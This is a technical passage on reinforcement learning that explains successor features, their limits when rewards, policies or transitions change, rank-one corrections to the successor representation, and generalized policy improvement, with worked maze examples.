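The argument fails for a reward that nobody anticipated. Suppose that a coin worth 10 appears at Y. Y has no food or water, so φ(Y)·w is 0 for every w, and regression cannot fit the coin's reward. If the designer adds a third feature for coins, φ·w can then express the reward, but the agent still has to learn to predict coins by visiting Y and letting the prediction spread back through the maze. That is as much work as learning a value function for the coin from scratch. An agent with the full successor representation would already have a column for Y.

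A reward function over the six states can be any list of six numbers, but two features can produce only weighted sums of the food list and the water list. These sums make up the span of the features. A single feature gives only multiples of itself, as *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) notes. The restriction is severe when the goal is to reach a particular state. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) objects that every state the agent might later have to reach needs its own feature before learning begins. Barreto and colleagues used 12 targets for a simulated robot arm, with the distance to each as a feature.

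A reward that depends on combinations of features can also fall outside their span. Suppose objects are orange or blue and are boxes or triangles, with one feature for each of these four properties. If orange boxes and blue triangles are worth 1 and the other two kinds are worth 0, no weights fit. An orange box and a blue triangle together have each property once, as do a blue box and an orange triangle, so any w gives the two pairs the same total reward, but the actual totals are 2 and 0. The best linear fit gives every object 0.5, so it cannot help the agent choose which to pick up.

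In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) tested this with objects of these four kinds. Their agents learned 300 tasks in sequence, with a random reward for each combination of colour and form. Some agents used successor features, and others used a method that predicts how often each combination will occur. The two methods performed about equally when the rewards were nearly linear, but agents using successor features earned less than half as much on the least linear tasks. In a second experiment, a simulated car received the most reward at particular distances from three markers, and the features were the distances. A linear weight can only favour being nearer or farther away. Successor features did worse than Q-learning, which could not transfer anything between tasks.

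Adding a feature for each combination of properties solves the problem with the coloured objects but takes more storage, since ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations. The extreme case is one feature per state, which can express any reward on states but again requires the table that successor features replaced.

How much an agent loses when its features fit a reward only approximately depends on the size of the error. Barreto and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that its loss compared with the best policy is at most

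2/(1 − γ) × (the largest error in the fitted reward + two further terms)

The further terms depend on how close the fitted task is to one the agent has already solved, and on errors in the stored values. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 per step allows a loss of up to 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent could never earn more than 10, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In a more encouraging experiment from the same paper, Barreto and colleagues gave an agent features that could express only tasks in which two of four object types had equal rewards, then tested it on tasks where those two rewards differed. Performance fell in some tasks, but usually not by much. This was a mild violation of the assumption, because the features still described the other two object types correctly.

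The choice of features therefore determines which goals the agent can adopt without relearning. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that, averaged over random rewards, a standard measure of error in the estimated values depends only on the number of independent features, while the returns also depend on which features are chosen.

### States that share the same features

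In the food and water maze, A, C and Y all have the features (0, 0) but different futures. The successor features of going left at A are (3.24, 0.9), but at Y, where the episode ends, they are (0, 0). The agent therefore cannot compute ψ from φ alone and must know which state it is in. In the four rooms, two objects of the same class also have identical features, even if one is beside the agent and the other is in the farthest room.

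No choice of w can give different rewards to two states with the same features. Changing the weights can make the thirsty agent prefer water, but it can't make the agent prefer the water at B to equally good water elsewhere. With the successor representation, this would take a change to only one entry in r, because each state has its own.

The agent also loses information about how its world is connected. Its successor features are Ψ = MΦ, where M is the successor representation and Φ has one row per state and one column per feature. An agent with an exact M can recover the one-step transitions of its policy, but with two features for six states it cannot recover M from Ψ. If C led to a different room with one portion of food and three of water, the agent's predictions at A would be the same. Successor features keep what the agent needs to value a policy under the chosen features but discard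 much of the rest of its model of the world.

### Related methods

In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues connect successor features to similar quantities from several other lines of research. One is the general value function, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011. It predicts any signal the designer chooses in place of reward, such as a sensor reading. Each component of ψ is a general value function whose signal is one feature. Sutton and colleagues proposed that an agent could hold its knowledge of the world as a large collection of such predictions. Successor features add a way to compute the value of a policy, as a weighted sum of the predictions, and a reason to prefer signals that help to express rewards.

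Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. Its methods often assume that rewards are linear in features, and compare policies by their discounted feature expectations, which are successor features averaged over the starting states. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate value for each objective, such as speed and safety, and combines them with weights that express a preference. This is the same calculation, ψ·w, but each component is an objective that somebody cares about, while a successor feature may be of no interest until a later task gives it a weight. *Reward Bases* uses a similar scheme to model animals that seek several kinds of reward. It stores one value function for each kind, which amounts to a compressed successor representation, and performs as well as the full representation when rewards change, with much less computation.

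At about the time Barreto and colleagues were writing, Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues, and separately Jingwei Zhang and colleagues, proposed neural networks that learn φ, ψ and w together from experience. Both groups' proposals appeared in 2016. Both groups discussed moving agents between tasks, but neither combined the successor features of several policies to choose actions.

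## What stored predictions take for granted: the old policy and the old environment

Multiplying M^π or ψ^π by new reward weights gives the exact value of the policy π under a new goal, so an agent doesn't have to learn a new value function. Murphy credits the successor representation with "the flexibility of model-based RL" for this reason. But the agent learned π while pursuing the old goal, and the new goal may require different behavior. The predictions also depend on the transitions the agent met while learning them, and those can change too.

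### An exact value for the wrong policy

In the policy revaluation test, the maze has X = 0, Y = 10 and Z = 5. The agent learned its predictions when X was the best place to go, so they assume that it turns left at B. It stores one row for each state and action:

| Starting state and action | Predicted visits | Value under the new rewards | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | A 1, B 0.9, X 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 |
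| A, right | A 1, C 0.9, Z 0.81 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| B, left | B 1, X 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, right | B 1, Y 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent goes right at A and misses the 8.1. If it started at B, however, it would compare 0 with 9 and correctly turn right. Its value for going left at A is based on a later choice that it would no longer make.

The mistake can last, because an agent that goes right at A never returns to B and never updates the row for going left. One exploratory step to the left would correct it here. At B, the agent would choose right, and with α = 1 the temporal-difference rule would replace the row for (A, left) with 1 on A, 0.9 on B and 0.81 on Y. In a longer maze, the correction would have to spread back one state at a time.

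The old predictions are still somewhat useful, because choosing the action with the highest Q^π always gives a policy at least as good as π, a standard result that Russek and colleagues mention. In the maze, the old policy would earn 0 under the new rewards, while the improved policy earns 4.05. The improved policy turns right at both A and B. If the agent then learned that policy's predictions, the row for going left at A would include Y, and the agent would go left after the next comparison. Alternating between evaluating and improving a policy, called policy iteration, eventually finds the best policy, but every round needs a new M.

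Reward revaluation doesn't cause this problem because the best choice at B stays the same. With X = 5 and Z = 10, the agent should still turn left at B if it gets there, so the prediction in the row for A is still right.

An agent could try to avoid committing its predictions to one route by learning them while acting at random. If it tosses a coin at B, the row for going left at A has 0.405 for both X and Y. With Y = 10, going left is then worth 4.05, the same as going right. If Z were worth 6, the agent would go right for 4.86, although it could still get 8.1 by going left and then right. Each further coin toss on the way to a reward halves the reward's predicted value again. In Russek and colleagues' simulated maze, predictions learned from random wandering led the agent along the shortest path, but that maze had only one reward, so the agent did not have to weigh a large, hard-to-reach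 reward against a smaller one.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose a model of planning in the brain that also reuses a stored map tied to a default policy, but replaces the average over actions with a soft maximum. If the default policy tosses a coin at B, the average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. One kind of soft maximum, log(½e⁰ + ½e¹⁰), gives about 9.3, close to the true best of 10. However, the soft maximum is biased towards the default policy. If the default turned right at B only once in a million times, the same formula would give about 0.02, and the agent would again ignore Y.

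### A goal that moves from corner to corner

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) make the objection with two small tasks in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The tasks have the same states, actions (a and b) and deterministic transitions, and differ only in the rewards of two transitions. In one task, the best policy always takes a. In the other, it takes b in state φ₂ and a everywhere else. The successor features of the two best policies differ at φ₂, and also at φ₁, because the agent goes from φ₁ to φ₂. States A and B in the six-state maze correspond to φ₁ and φ₂. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that, in a new task, old successor features can only give the agent a starting point for finding the best policy.

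Another test of this used a 10 × 10 grid where the agent moved up, down, left or right, slipped sideways 5 percent of the time, and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. One agent learned successor features and reward weights from batches of transitions. The other used fitted Q-iteration, a batch version of Q-learning. Each combination of square and action had its own feature, so the features could represent every reward exactly. This ruled out a limited feature span as the cause of any failure to transfer.

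When the start and goal moved by one square every 400 episodes, the agent with successor features lost much less performance at each move than the agent with Q-values. It also did much better when it kept its successor features than when it relearned them from scratch. Such a small move barely changes the best route, so the old predictions remain nearly correct.

In a harder test, the goal moved through all four corners, staying in each for 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner. After every move, both agents went back to exploring, choosing all their actions at random in the first episode, about 42 percent after 20 episodes, and about 17 percent after 50. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode and the agent with Q-values averaged 99.5. The shortest route is 18 steps.

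Lehnert and colleagues then fixed exploration at 30 percent. The agent with successor features learned to reach the first corner, but after the goal moved it hit the limit of 200 steps per episode. It succeeded again only when the goal returned to a place like the first one.

Policy dependence explains both results. With renewed exploration, the agent stopped following its route to the old corner and collected transitions from across the grid. It used them to learn predictions for a new route, with its old predictions giving it a head start. Without renewed exploration, it kept choosing most of its actions from its predictions for the old route, and most of its new data came from that route. The error in its successor features also swung between very low and very high values during the corner test. The grid's connections never changed, so if the predictions had depended only on those connections,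 the error should have settled once the predictions were accurate.

The failure has other possible causes. Exploration also helps the agent find the new goal, which it must do before learning the new reward weights. The failing run had a 200-step limit instead of 4,000, which left less time to find the goal by chance. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from policy dependence. The two small tasks are stronger evidence for the objection, because there the features differ even if the agent learns perfectly.

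### Which representations carry over

In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) prove that learning linear successor features produces the same values at every step as ordinary temporal-difference learning, provided the agent knows the reward weights and both methods start from matching estimates. Within a single task, successor features are therefore another form of value function, and they depend on a policy just as a value function does.

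Lehnert and Littman then ask what an agent could keep instead, and look at ways of compressing an environment by treating several states as one. A value-predictive representation merges states with equal values under some policy. With the starting rewards, and an agent that tosses a coin at B, B and C both have a value of 4.5, so this representation can merge them. An agent that cannot tell B from C has no reason to prefer left at A, even though B offers 10 and C only 5. A reward-predictive representation merges two states only if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected rewards from both. It keeps B and C apart because turning left at B gives 10.

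They learn such a representation by requiring it to predict immediate rewards and the successor features of a policy that acts at random. The representation also works for other policies because there is a separate prediction for each possible first action, and such predictions contain the full dynamics, as inverting the action-based M showed. The method uses the successor features only to test which states are equivalent, and the agent does not carry them into the next task.

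In one experiment, agents compressed a 10 × 10 grid into 50 groups of squares, then reused the groups in a second grid with different rewards and transitions. The value-predictive agent had merged different corners because they had similar values in the first grid. In the second grid those corners needed different actions, and the agent almost never found a good route. The reward-predictive agent had merged mostly neighbouring squares, and often found a near-optimal route with less data than an agent that learned a model of all 100 squares.

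An experiment with a combination lock showed where this kind of reuse stops working. The lock had three dials of five digits, and the right dial spun at random, so 25 groups of states were enough to describe all 125 combinations. When the experimenters changed the winning combination and reversed the left dial, an agent that had learned these groups did almost as well as one designed to ignore the right dial. When the middle dial spun at random instead and the right one mattered, the old groups made the agent slower than plain Q-learning.

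Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared reusing the groups with reusing successor features directly. Their agents learned five mazes in sequence, built from two mirror images that required a different action in every square. Agents that reused successor features did worse over the sequence than agents that learned them from scratch for each maze. In another task, agents learned to play one guitar scale and then another. After ten episodes on the second scale, the agent with reward-predictive groups played it correctly, while the agent reusing successor features had not yet learned it, although the two scales shared the notes from C to G.

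These results support a narrower kind of reuse than successor features seemed to offer. The agent keeps its knowledge of which differences between states matter, so it has less to relearn, but it still has to relearn transitions and rewards and work out a new policy for each new task.

### When the environment changes

For transition revaluation, the rewards return to X = 10, Y = 0 and Z = 5, but left from B now leads to Z, and C leads to X. The agent learns this by visiting B and C without walking there from A. With α = 1, the row for (B, left) becomes 1 on B and 0.9 on Z, and the row for C becomes 1 on C and 0.9 on X. The rows for A don't change, so going left from A still appears to lead to X and be worth 8.1. The agent goes left, reaches Z and gets 4.05.

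| Test | Stored value of left at A | Stored value of right at A | Agent's choice | Return the agent gets | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | 4.05 | 8.1 | right | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Policy revaluation | 0 | 4.05 | right | 4.05 | 8.1 |
| Transition revaluation | 8.1 | 4.05 | left | 4.05 | 8.1 |

Experimenters can look for this pattern in people and animals, since neither a planner nor an agent with only old values for A would show it.

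The temporal-difference rule changes only the row of the state the agent has just left, so visiting B cannot correct the row for A, even though that row now contradicts the row for B. An agent with the state-only matrix and one step of look-ahead would still choose correctly at A, because it would use the new rows for B and C. It would fail if there were another state between A and B. Russek and colleagues simulate a larger case based on Tolman's detour experiments, in which the agent learns the shortest path to a reward and then finds a barrier across it. Once a planner has learned about the barrier from the square beside it, its choices at the distant starting point change immediately, but those of an agent relying on a stored successor representation do not.

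### Correcting every row at once

The agent does not have to walk the whole route again if it can do some algebra. Suppose that only the transitions out of state s change. Write p for the old row of P^π for s, p′ for the new row, and d for the difference p′ − p. If eₛ is a column with a 1 in the position of s and zeros elsewhere, the new transition matrix is P^π + eₛd, and the new successor representation M′ satisfies

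(I − γP^π − γeₛd) M′ = I

Moving the last term to the right and multiplying both sides by M = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ gives

M′ = M + γ (Meₛ)(dM′)

Meₛ is the column of M for s, and dM′ is an unknown row. Multiplying this equation by d on the left gives dM′ = dM + γ(dMeₛ)(dM′), where dMeₛ is a single number. Solving for dM′ and substituting it back gives

M′ = M + γ (Meₛ)(dM) / (1 − γ dMeₛ)

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves it in the same way for agents that must perform well even if the environment's transitions differ from what they expect. The correction is called a rank-one update because the matrix it adds is one column multiplied by one row.

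The agent does not even need the old transitions. The recursion for M says that γpM = M(s,·) − 1ₛ, so the correction to each row i becomes

M′(i,·) = M(i,·) + M(i,s) × [ 1ₛ + γp′M − M(s,·) ] / [ M(s,s) − γp′Meₛ ]

The first bracket is the temporal-difference error at s, averaged over the new transitions. Temporal-difference learning applies this error only to the row for s, but the formula applies it to every row, in proportion to how often the agent expects to reach s from that row's state. States from which the agent never reaches s need no correction.

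In the changed maze, the error at B is −0.9 on X and +0.9 on Z, and the denominator is 1. The row for (A, left) has 0.9 on B, so its correction is 0.9 times this error, or −0.81 on X and +0.81 on Z. The same calculation for C moves 0.81 from Z to X in the row for (A, right). Going left is now worth 4.05 and going right 8.1, so the agent goes right, even though it has not revisited A since the maze changed.

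The denominator matters when the agent can return to s. If moving left from B led back to A, the agent would circle between A and B forever, and the denominator would be 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. B's entry in its own row would rise from 1 to 1/0.19, or about 5.3 discounted visits. The denominator is never zero, because starting from another state never gives more expected visits to s than starting from s itself, so the subtracted term is at most γM(s,s).

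To use the formula, the agent must have an accurate M, know which state's transitions changed, and know all the new probabilities in p′. In a maze where each move always has the same result, the agent can learn p′ from one visit, but when results are random it has to estimate p′ from repeated visits. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* derives a version of the formula for the random case that gives each new observation from s a weight of 1/nₛ, where nₛ is the number of times the agent has sampled s.

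That version suits an agent still learning about a fixed environment, but it responds slowly when the environment changes. If the agent has gone from B to X 99 times and then goes from B to Z once, it estimates the probability of Z at only 1 percent. If it has as many old observations of C as of B, it will start going right at A only when the new observations at B and C outnumber the old ones. To respond faster, the agent has to recognise that the environment has changed and discard its old data.

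The correction also changes up to |S|² entries. With a thousand states, that is up to a million entries, while a temporal-difference update changes a thousand. The correction still takes much less computation than inverting the whole matrix again, which the method in *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* does when its one-step model changes. In small experiments in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, the full rank-one update made values converge much faster than temporal differences did. Updating only a sample of the entries was unstable unless the learning rates were so small that this advantage disappeared.

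The same formula works when the agent's policy changes, since this also changes rows of P^π. If the agent turns right at B instead of left, the row for B changes from X to Y. Using p′ for the new choice moves 0.81 from X to Y in M's row for (A, left), which raises the value of (A, left) to 8.1. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) uses this step to update an inverse each time a policy changes in one state, as part of computing the Whittle index, which ranks competing projects. But a new goal often changes the best action in many states. When Lehnert, Tellex and Littman moved the goal to another corner, the best action changed across much of the grid. Correcting M for each of |S| states takes on the order of |S|³ operations, as does inverting the whole matrix.

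### Ways to keep predictions usable

An agent could store predictions for several policies. If it also had the row for going left at A and then right at B, it would compare that policy's value of 8.1 with the 0 from its old policy and go left. Generalized policy improvement makes this comparison in every state. The agent cannot store predictions for every policy, since a grid of 100 squares with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰, policies that choose one action in each square. Its success depends on whether it has learned a policy close enough to the one the new goal requires.

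The agent could learn one function that takes a description of the policy as input, instead of keeping a separate matrix for each policy. It could then estimate predictions for policies it has never followed, but only as well as the function generalizes from the policies it was trained on. This does not help when the environment changes, because the predictions for every policy still assume the old transitions.

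Russek and colleagues consider agents that update M by computation when they make a choice, or by replaying past experience between choices. An agent that recomputes M from a stored P^π solves the changed maze, because it replaces the rows for B and C, and the inversion spreads the change to A. It still fails policy revaluation unless it also stores the results of the actions its old policy avoided.

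Replay can correct both kinds of error if the agent uses its current reward weights to choose the next action. In the policy revaluation test, it replays the remembered step from A to B, finds that going right is now best at B, and updates the row for (A, left) to include Y. In the changed maze, replaying the same step adds Z to that row. One replayed step is enough because B is next to A, but a longer maze would need more. The new predictions are for the new goal's policy, so the agent has to replay again when the goal changes. It also has to choose which memories to replay, because replaying a trip from B to X from before the environment changed would put X back into the row for B.

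## Generalized policy improvement: combining several known policies for a new goal

An agent that has learned several policies does not have to pick one and follow it to the end. It can compare them again in every state. Barreto and colleagues introduced this idea in their 2016 paper on successor features and called it generalized policy improvement, or GPI. Suppose the agent has policies π₁ to πₙ and can compute the value of each under its new rewards. In state s it takes the action

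π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a)

For each action, the inner maximum is the highest return the agent expects from taking that action and then following one of its stored policies. The argmax picks the action with the largest such return. The agent repeats this comparison in each state, so it can switch from one policy to another.

Successor features remove most of the computation needed to evaluate n old policies under a new goal, because the agent gets each value from ψ^πᵢ(s,a)·w. With |A| actions and d features, a decision takes n × |A| × d multiplications once the agent has the predictions. Without successor features, as Barreto and colleagues point out, the agent could spend the same effort on n rounds of ordinary policy iteration, each of which improves on the last.

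GPI needs only a value for each stored policy, so it does not require linear rewards. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies GPI to predictions of how often each feature vector will occur, which Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested as an alternative to successor features.

### Two policies in the maze

In the policy revaluation test discussed earlier, X = 0, Y = 10 and Z = 5. The agent has stored a left-left policy, which goes left at A and at B, and a right-right policy, which goes right at A and would go right at B. From A, the left-left policy earns 0 and the right-right policy earns 4.05.

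| State and action | Value if left-left follows | Value if right-right follows | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, right | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| B, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, right | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The GPI agent goes left at A and right at B, a route neither stored policy takes, and earns 8.1, the best possible return. The right-right policy never reaches B from A, but its prediction for going left at A includes what happens when the agent then follows that policy, which goes right at B and reaches Y.

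The right-right policy's predictions would have been enough by themselves here, but the left-left policy is useful under other rewards. With the starting rewards, X = 10 and Y = 0, the right-right predictions give going left a value of 0, so an agent with only that policy would go right for a value of 4.05. An agent with both policies would go left for 8.1. After the first move, the agent has a choice only at B, and the two policies include both options there, so GPI over this pair finds the best route for any rewards on the six states.

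Now suppose the second policy goes right at A but would go left at B. With Y = 10, its value for going left at A falls from 8.1 to 0. GPI then goes right at A and earns only 4.05, the same as the agent with one stored policy, because both policies' values for going left at A assume a left turn at B.

### Why the combined policy is never worse

The return of 4.05 is consistent with the guarantee that Barreto and colleagues prove, which compares GPI with the stored policies and not with the best possible policy. If the stored values are exact, then for every state and action

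Q^π(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a)

To prove this, write Qmax(s,a) for the right-hand side. For any stored policy πᵢ,

Q^πᵢ(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Q^πᵢ(s′,πᵢ(s′))
≤ r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Qmax(s′,π(s′))

The second line holds because Qmax is at least as large as Q^πᵢ for every action, and π picks the action with the largest Qmax. Since this is true of every πᵢ, it is true of the best one, so

Qmax(s,a) ≤ r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Qmax(s′,π(s′))

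The Qmax on the right obeys the same inequality, so we can substitute it repeatedly. After k substitutions, the right side contains the expected rewards from k steps of following π, plus a remainder multiplied by γᵏ. The remainder shrinks to zero as k grows, leaving Q^π(s,a), which completes the proof.

If one stored policy is at least as good as the others in every state, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement on that policy. Otherwise, the combined policy is better than each stored policy in at least one state and worse in none.

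### Errors in the stored values

An agent rarely has exact values. Suppose every stored value is within ε of the true one. The guarantee then weakens to

Q^π(s,a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The 2 appears because the agent may overestimate a bad action by ε and underestimate a good one by ε, so it can choose an action whose true value is 2ε lower. If it does this at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ).

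In the maze, the agent with the left-left and right-right policies should value left at 8.1 and right at 4.05. If errors of ε = 2.1 change these values to 6.0 and 6.15, it goes right and loses 4.05, just under 2ε = 4.2. The theorem allows a loss of up to 42 because it also covers environments where the agent can repeat such a mistake forever. Barreto and colleagues point out that ordinary policy improvement with approximate values can incur the same loss.

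Taking a maximum over more policies makes it more likely that at least one policy's value estimate for a bad action is too high, and GPI will then choose that action. Barreto and colleagues deal with this by continuing to train whichever stored successor features determined the agent's last choice. They keep the reward weights of each old task so that the agent can work out what the old policy would do next.

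### How close the new goal is to an old one

A second theorem compares GPI with the best policy for the new task. Suppose each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for a task with weights wⱼ, and the new task has weights w. Let φmax be the length of the longest feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ the distance between the two weight vectors. Then

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where Q* is the value of the best policy for the new task. The reasoning is short if ε is zero. Let δ be the largest difference between the old and new rewards in any single step. Switching between the two reward functions changes the value of any fixed policy by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, or δ/(1 − γ). The new task's best policy loses at most this much when we value it under the old rewards, where πⱼ is at least as good. Switching back to the new rewards costs πⱼ at most the same amount again. So πⱼ comes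 within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the best return, and GPI does no worse than πⱼ. Finally, δ is at most φmax‖w − wⱼ‖.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. In the maze with food and water, φmax is 4, because X has four portions of food. Suppose the agent has solved the hungry task, with weights (1, 0.2), and the thirsty task, with weights (0.2, 1), and now values both equally, with weights (1, 1). Both solved tasks are 0.8 away from the new one, so with γ = 0.9 the bound on its loss is 20 × 4 × 0.8 = 64. But the best return from A is 4.14, and GPI achieves it by going left.

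More generally, no step's reward can be larger in size than φmax‖w‖, so no policy can lose more than 2φmax‖w‖/(1 − γ). The bound for generalized policy improvement therefore adds information only when w is closer to some solved task than to zero. It also depends on the scale of the weights, because doubling the hungry weights to (2, 0.4) leaves the best policy unchanged but allows a loss of about 82. The bound is useful for small changes in the weights. If they move from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.21), the agent can lose at most 0.8, compared with a best return of about 3.4.

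### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI in their four-room environment. Every 20,000 transitions, they drew a new reward for each of the three object classes, uniformly between −1 and 1, and told the agent that the task had changed. The reward for reaching the goal was always 1. After each change, the GPI agent stored its current successor features and began learning a new set. The experiment ran for 250 tasks, or five million transitions.

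The experiments compared the GPI agent with two others. One used Q-learning and reset its value estimates at the start of each task, which worked better than keeping them. The other used probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method. At the start of each episode it picked one policy from its library, favouring those that had scored well, and followed that policy for some of the steps. GPI instead chooses among its policies in every state.

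Over 30 runs, policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and GPI earned more than twice that of policy reuse. Barreto and colleagues tried 27 settings for policy reuse and nine for their own method and reported the best of each, so the tuning did not favour GPI. An agent that had to learn its features from data on the first 20 tasks also did well, and it reached good performance sooner than an agent with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features were active in more places, which gave the agent more to learn from.

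This result could have come from separating rewards from predictions rather than from GPI, so the experiment also included the agent with GPI switched off. That version still beat policy reuse early on, but the two soon improved at the same rate. With GPI on, the agent stayed well ahead of both. GPI is therefore the more likely source of most of the gain, at least in an environment whose rewards fit the features. However, the agent had to store every policy. By the last task it had 250 sets of 1,808 parameters and had to evaluate all of them at each decision.

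The other experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent got more reward the closer the tip of the arm was to the current target. It trained on four targets, for 200,000 transitions each, and the researchers tested it on all 12. It had one neural network per training target to predict successor features, and every transition trained all four networks. On each training target, it quickly performed nearly as well as a deep Q-learning agent trained on that target alone. Its performance on the eight other targets also improved, although it had not learned a policy for any of them.

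Although those eight targets were new tasks, the agent's features already included them, since it had been learning to predict its distance from all 12 targets from the beginning. The 2018 paper by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues later used the same rule with deep networks in the three-dimensional room described earlier.

### How many policies are enough

The distance bound guarantees a small loss only if many tasks have already been solved. For it to guarantee a loss of at most 1 when γ is 0.9 and φmax is 1, every possible task must lie within 0.05 of a solved one. With two weights, each between 0 and 1, that takes more than 120 solved tasks, because each covers a circle with an area of less than 0.008. With four weights, it takes more than 32,000.

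Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, read the bound this way and conclude that guaranteeing optimal behavior in general would require the policies for infinitely many weight vectors. But in a finite problem, a finite number of policies is enough for all weight vectors, because the number of policies that choose one action per state is huge but finite, and at least one of them is optimal for any rewards.

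Seen from the starting state, each policy has a fixed vector of successor features ψ^π, so its value ψ^π·w changes linearly with w. The best possible value is the largest of these linear functions:

v*(w) = max_π ψ^π·w

A maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear, and it is convex, which means that it never lies above a straight line drawn between two of its points. In the maze with food and water, let t be the weight on water and 1 − t the weight on food. The three routes from A have these values:

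| Route from A | Discounted food and water | Value at weight t |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | (3.24, 0.9) | 3.24 − 2.34t |
| Left, then right | (0, 0.9) | 0.9t |
| Right | (0.81, 2.43) | 0.81 + 1.62t |

As t rises from 0, the best value falls from 3.24 to about 1.80 at t ≈ 0.61, where going left twice and going right are equally good. It then rises to 2.43 at t = 1. Going left and then right is not best for any t between 0 and 1, so two policies are enough for every task of this kind.

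Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call such a collection a convex coverage set. It contains an optimal policy for every weight vector the agent might face, and adding random policies doesn't improve it. If the agent tosses a coin at A between going left twice and going right, it gets (2.025, 1.665), halfway between the two. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that mixing can produce vectors that no deterministic policy reaches, but for a linear goal a mixture is worth only the average of its parts. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) states that the achievable vectors in a finite problem form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. For any linear goal, at least one of these corners is optimal.

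An agent with a complete coverage set can pick an optimal policy for its new weights from that set. GPI over the set is also optimal, because it does at least as well as the best stored policy.

### Choosing which tasks to solve

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) adapts an algorithm called optimistic linear support to build a coverage set without trying every policy. The algorithm chooses the next task to solve by looking at where, across tasks, the best of the current policies changes.

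In the maze, the algorithm begins with the extreme tasks, where only food or only water counts. It learns to go left twice for food and right for water. The value lines of these two policies cross at t ≈ 0.61, which is called a corner weight. The most any policy can collect from A is 3.24 food or 2.43 water, as found in the extreme tasks, so no policy can be worth more than 0.39 × 3.24 + 0.61 × 2.43 ≈ 2.74 at the corner. The current policies are worth 1.80 there, so a new policy could add at most 0.94. The algorithm is named for this optimistic estimate and uses it to decide which corner to examine first. When it solves the task at t ≈ 0.61, the best return is still 1.80, so there are no more corners to check and the set is complete.

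Checking only the corners is enough because the best possible value is convex, while the value of the current policies is a straight line between neighbouring corners. The gap between the two values is therefore convex on each of these intervals, so it is largest at one of the ends. If the gap is zero at every corner, it is zero everywhere. The same argument works with more features, where the intervals become flat-sided regions.

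The algorithm can also stop early. If the best stored policy for each task is within ε of optimal, then GPI over the same policies is also within ε, and often closer. Alegre and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a submarine looks for treasure, with one feature for the treasure's value and another for time. After three iterations, GPI over the three learned policies recovered every other policy in the coverage set. On a robot arm with four targets, their method found a better solution in five iterations than competing methods found in fifteen. Saving a few iterations matters because the agent has to learn a whole new policy in each one.

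The theory covers weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The justification given is that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change the best policy. That is true, but such scaling cannot make a negative weight positive. An agent that must also avoid things would need a second copy of each feature with its sign reversed, which doubles the number of features.

Coverage sets can be very large. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an example in which the agent passes through d stages and can collect or skip one unit of a different feature at each. Any combination of choices can be best, depending on which weights are positive, so a library with a complete policy for every case needs 2ᵈ policies, or about a million for 20 features. The paper proposes storing only useful first actions and planning the rest once the goal is known.

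That count applies to an agent that picks one stored policy and follows it. In this example, GPI needs only one policy, the one that collects everything. At each stage, that policy's predictions for the later stages are the same whether the agent collects or skips now, so the agent collects exactly the units with positive weights. The size of the coverage set is an upper limit on the number of policies GPI needs, and the actual number can be much smaller.

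### Policies that avoid as well as collect

The set of base policies that GPI combines is also called a behavior basis. A natural choice is one policy per feature, each trained with a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the rest. This basis can fail when a feature becomes harmful. In the maze, the policies for food alone and water alone may both turn left at B, since a water-seeking agent has no reason to prefer either direction there. If food now has a weight of −1 and water a weight of 0.2, the agent values left at −3.06 and right at −0.32, so it goes right and picks up a portion of food. Going left and then right would have been worth 0.18, but neither base policy avoids the food at X.

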